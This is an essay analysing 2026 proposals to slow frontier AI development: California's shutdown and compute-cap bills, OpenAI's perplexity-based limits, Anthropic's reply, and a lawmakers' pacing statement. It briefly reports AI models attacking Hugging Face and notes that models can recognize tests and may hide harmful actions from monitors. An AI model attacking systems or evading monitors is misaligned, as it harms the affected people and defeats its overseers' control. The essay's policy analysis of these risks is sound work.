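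A bigger difficulty is that the state would have to know about the emergency. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models only after the attack had ended, so California officials could not have ordered a shutdown in time. The power therefore depends on expanding incident reporting, which the same report recommends, and on lawmakers replacing a definition in SB 53 that excluded this attack.

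Drafters would also have to specify what a company must shut down. The models that attacked Hugging Face were research models with no customers, so an order to take ChatGPT offline would not have stopped them. An order covering every running copy, including those in training and testing, would have stopped them. But a company could not shut down copies that outsiders run from weights they have already downloaded.

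The proposed cap on RSI is weakly defined. The summary describes RSI as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". A company could stay outside that definition by having an engineer approve each step, even if the engineer approves everything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. If supervision counts as input, the cap would cover none of that work, even if the share rose to 90 percent. A workable definition would have to be based on how much of the work AI does, whether or not a person approves it.

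The recommendations don't bind anyone until the legislature acts. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so they will also need the support of a successor who did not commission them.

### The "speed limits" bill

Becker's bill adopts one of the report's ideas, the cap on RSI, and adds some of the mechanisms for implementing it. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, which independent evaluators would verify. A company could use only a certain share of its computing power for RSI and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

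#### What sets off the limits

Public descriptions of the bill differ on when the limits apply. In the account above, the cap and the waiting period seem to apply from the start, and the office adjusts them. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) says the office gains powers only when AI is found to be advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or make developers spend a percentage of their computing power on reducing risk. Certain "regulatory findings by lawmakers" would trigger this authority, but they could instead lead to work with companies on alternatives.

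The first version would constrain developers far more than the second, even if both used the same percentages. Under the first, the limit applies by default, and a company has to persuade the office to loosen it. Under the second, no limit applies until somebody makes a finding. If that job falls to the legislature, which is out of session for part of each year, a generation of models could be released and replaced before the finding is made.

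#### A cap on a share

The cap limits the *share* of computing power a company may devote to RSI, so the amount it allows grows with the company's total. If the share is 20 percent, a company with a million chips may use 200,000 of them for RSI. If it doubles its chips within a year, it may use 400,000. To hold the amount at 200,000, the office would have to cut the share to 10 percent. Quarterly reviews make that possible, but they also give companies four chances a year to lobby against a cut.

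The waiting period is simpler. If a developer now produces a new generation of models every four months and had to wait two more before using each one to train the next, it would go from three generations a year to two. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because staff could prepare the next training run while they waited. An inspector could check the date a model started work much more easily than the purpose of every computation.

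The hard part of applying the cap is judging a project's purpose. A team that trains a model to find errors in computer code could call this safety research, but the same skill would help the model write its successor. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, it should still work when companies relabel their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They say that counting everything a company does would pass all three tests but leave no room for safety work. They propose narrow exceptions and would rather count a harmless project as a capabilities activity than miss a harmful one. That seems the right default for a statute, since the company knows more about the project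 than the official does, but some real safety research would use up a company's allowance.

#### Who is covered and who checks

Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. A ranking keeps the rule current because there is always a top five. But drafters would need to choose a measure of speed, and the developer in sixth place would have no duties even if it were only slightly slower. A company near the boundary might not know its rank, since it can't see its rivals' computing budgets.

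Companies can produce the figures, because Anthropic has already published a breakdown of its computing use. Verifying them every month would be harder. METR needed eleven weeks for its autumn assessment of automated research at Anthropic, and reported that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. A monthly check would have to be narrower, perhaps comparing the company's totals with logs from its data centers. It is also unsettled who would pay, and Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

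#### What is still undrafted

The public descriptions leave out the size of the cap, the length of the wait, the definition of RSI and the penalty. A notice from Senator Josh Becker's office, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, mentions transparency, accountability and safeguards only in general terms. The bill's title also varies between descriptions. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Safety Act and describes only the duty to disclose how much computing power goes to safety research.

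The disclosure duty might be the only part that survives. Company lobbyists will concentrate on the binding cap, because it would cost companies a great deal and disclosure costs them little. Becker's bill also competes with two from Senator Jerry McNerney, one for a temporary pause on RSI and another for continuous human oversight by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a moratorium, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, which covers much of the rest of the agency's report.

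Ordinary bills that California passes in 2027 take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house votes to start them sooner. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research in November 2026, so the limits could take effect more than a year after the development they are meant to slow.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as confidence in safety and security techniques grows and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence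 than surrender humanity's control over its future. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken this commitment, because nobody can identify which training run surrenders control.

The details come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published eight days earlier. It proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

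An earlier OpenAI plan for federal regulation had the same kind of gap. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the plan specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than it specified the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

#### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* tokens the probability *pᵢ*, then

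perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

Suppose two models read "She put the kettle on", and each has to predict the last four words.

| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| put | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| kettle | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| on | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Average of −ln *p*** | **1.15** | **0.48** |
| **Perplexity** | **3.16** | **1.62** |

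Model A's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely words, and model B's to choosing among fewer than two. A lower number is better. Researchers usually report the average before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

Developers measure perplexity on text that the model did not see in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's scores, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the scores are natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

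#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first large training run. He sees three problems with using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes with some of his figures:

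- Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can move the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The figures strongly support the first objection. They list the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on the AECI, an index of overall capability. The last column adds a hypothetical limit that forbids any loss below 0.90.

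| Model | Loss | AECI | Would the limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This evidence is from older models, and the relation may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. If pretraining is again driving progress, loss will be more informative to officials than it was in 2024. He doubts that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact, but OpenAI admits it had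 only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

The second objection matters more for a rule than for research. Developers now want low loss, so none has a reason to make it look worse, but once a limit exists, a company near it would benefit from a higher loss. In the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberately spoiling a model's score on a particular set of text would be trivial.

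Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole passage, with a total −ln *p* of 117. A company that splits the passage into 130 tokens reports a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 180 reports 0.65. The first is far from Pachocki's next window and the second is already past it, though the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, and several people at OpenAI replied that such adjustments are easy. But a shared limit would also require every company to use the same test text. Kaplan says that the companies' present figures can be used to compare only how fast loss is falling.

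#### Whether it could serve as a threshold

Perplexity would make a poor final test of which models are too capable. It misses what reinforcement learning adds. Altman and Brockman say they want to limit AI relative to people, but language models surpassed people at guessing the next token years ago, so perplexity can't show how far a model exceeds people at persuasion or hacking. Nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at a score of 0.70 either, and Pachocki admits he doesn't know.

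Loss would work better as a first filter, as training compute does in the EU. A developer can track loss during the training run and forecast it beforehand, so a limit could apply before the model exists. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. In Mowshowitz's article, a METR employee calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A limit on loss could therefore require a developer to stop and run further tests, and the results could determine whether it may continue.

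Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more closely but are harder to quantify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to automated research are getting harder to measure.

Stein-Perlman rejects any limit on models, because researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held and could make a sudden jump when it ended. He prefers caps on computing power and delays before deployment, which are roughly the two tools in Becker's bill.

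### The lawmakers' call

The September statement has the least legal force of the four. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) calls on "all frontier AI laboratories" to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The signers include the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Senator Scott Wiener's announcement of the statement, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), goes too far when it says the agreement "would require" companies to act immediately, because nobody has signed the agreement and it therefore binds no one.

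It makes more sense to judge the statement as a signal, but the lawmakers risked little by making it, because they set no deadline and named no consequence. They could have written that they would each introduce a mandatory pacing bill in January if the companies had not agreed on a framework by then. That threat would have given the companies a reason to start talking, and the lawmakers would have looked weak if they then did nothing.

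The statement may still have been useful in other ways. It showed companies that the people who write state AI laws now favor slowing development, which companies can consider when deciding what to offer voluntarily. Wiener had stopped short of calling for a full pause, according to Mission Local, so the statement also gave cautious politicians and executives a middle position they could adopt. And it committed the signers to joint negotiation and outside verification, which others can quote back to them if a weaker deal appears.

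By December, OpenAI had proposed shared limits, Anthropic had offered to collaborate on measuring them, and Becker had introduced his bill. The lawmakers probably deserve little credit for this, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed everyone involved and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed their own letter calling for a slowdown.

A letter from state lawmakers also can't protect competitors from US antitrust law, which they risk breaking if they agree to hold back their products. The statement's stopping point is vague as well. The companies are to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race to build more capable systems, but nobody has a common unit for measuring the two.

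### Redrafting OpenAI's weakest clause

The weakest part of OpenAI's proposal is the condition for crossing a limit. Pachocki would hold developers back "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". He calls the milestone concrete but gives only an example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A company could resume training by announcing that it had such a successor. He was asking the industry to write a standard, though, and didn't claim to have written one.

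The following redraft is an illustration. Its numbers are placeholders, and none of the companies named has agreed to it.

> OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI shall each stop training a model when its loss per character on the sealed text in Annex A falls below the equivalent of 0.70 on OpenAI's November 2026 scale. Each shall also stop when the model's score on the Annex B tests, taken during and after reinforcement learning, exceeds the limit stated there. A company that has stopped shall not resume training the model, use it for research or release it until a monitor that does not rely on the model's written reasoning has caught at least 95 percent of the harmful actions planted in the Annex C trial. A Verifier appointed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall run all the tests and may inspect training records without notice. Each company shall deposit $2 billion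 with a trustee and forfeit it if an arbitrator confirms a breach. Any change that weakens this clause requires the consent of four companies and the Verifier, and 90 days' public notice.

The clause answers all six questions, and each answer runs into an obstacle.

| Added detail | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Five named companies | Political: any of them can refuse, Chinese developers are outside the deal, and the companies may need an antitrust exemption |
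| Sealed text, scored per character | Technical: someone must keep the text out of every company's training data and detect deliberate attempts to score badly |
| A limit of 0.70 | Technical: nobody knows which abilities appear there, so it may be too late or needlessly early |
| Tests during and after reinforcement learning | Technical: models can recognize tests, and good tests become saturated |
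| A monitor that catches 95 percent | Technical: planted actions may be easier to catch than those of a model that is trying to hide |
| A Verifier with access to training records | Political: companies guard these records closely, and a federal body needs money, expert staff and independence from the White House |
| A $2 billion deposit | Political: directors would have to lock up shareholders' money to limit their own company |
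| Consent of four companies and the Verifier | Political: companies dislike outside vetoes, and a mistake in the clause would take months to correct |

The technical obstacles mostly affect how well the clause would work, while the political ones affect whether anyone would sign it. A group could begin with the sealed text and the Verifier, which place little burden on the companies, and learn from a year of scores before agreeing on the limit. But a company that sees from the scores that it will reach the limit first will argue for a higher one, so the group would do better to set the limit before it knows which company that will be.

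The deposit is the hardest to set. Suppose that breaking the clause would earn a company $50 million a month and that the Verifier has an even chance of proving it. The expected loss is $1 billion, enough to deter the company for 20 months. If executives believe that the first company to build a much stronger model will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, no deposit that a board would approve is large enough. Enforcing the clause would then require a government that could order the training to stop.
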